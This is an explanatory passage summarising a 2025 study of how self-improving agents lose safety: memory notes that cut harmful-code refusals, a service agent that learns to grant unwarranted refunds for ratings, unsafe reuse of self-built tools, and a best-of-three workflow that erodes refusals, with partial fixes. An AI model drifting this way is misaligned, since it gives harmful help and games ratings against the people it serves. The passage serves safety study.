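Many self-improving agents have no explicit safety rule to preserve and only try to do better at their tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how such self-improvement affects an agent's existing safeguards, using models from 2024 and 2025.

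In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes came from ordinary programming tasks, so a person reading them might have found nothing wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the change came from the lessons themselves or just from adding a lot of text about programming, but either would be a problem for an agent that relies on such notes.

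Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The record of this success led it to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The damage came from this general rule, so every stored memory, including the one about the refund, could have been accurate.

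#### Safe tools in unsafe places

Shao and colleagues also gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could create a tool in the first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks archives, then use it on an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite something elsewhere on the computer. On average across eight models, a language-model judge rated the agent's behavior unsafe in 65.5% of the second tasks.

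The cause was a faulty tool in 34.5% of all cases, and a good reviewer might have noticed the fault when the agent created the tool. In the other 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Reading the tool's code wouldn't have revealed this, because the mistake was the agent's later decision to use it.

One agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone. The tool did what the first task required, but approval for that task was little evidence that it was suitable for hospitals.

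#### Three attempts and a choice

The most surprising result came from AFlow, which Shao and colleagues used to improve a programming workflow over 20 iterations, starting from a single request to a model. The best version made three independent attempts and then asked the model to combine or choose between them. This common technique has nothing to do with safety, yet the system went from refusing 36.3% of harmful requests to refusing 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

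The researchers found that the final step tended to prefer more detailed answers. For a harmful request, a detailed answer is often a more dangerous one. Simple arithmetic suggests how this could reduce refusals so much. If each attempt has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

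$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

The result, 4.8%, is close to the measured 5.6%. The calculation is only a rough explanation, because a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. But it shows how a reviewer could have anticipated the problem by asking what the new step would do with two refusals and one answer.

Written warnings restored only part of the lost safety. An instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A safety reminder in AFlow's final step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. The researchers recommend scanning a tool's code when an agent creates it and checking again whenever the agent uses the tool somewhere new. They didn't test this combination, but the second check would at least address cases in which a sound tool was unsafe in its new use.
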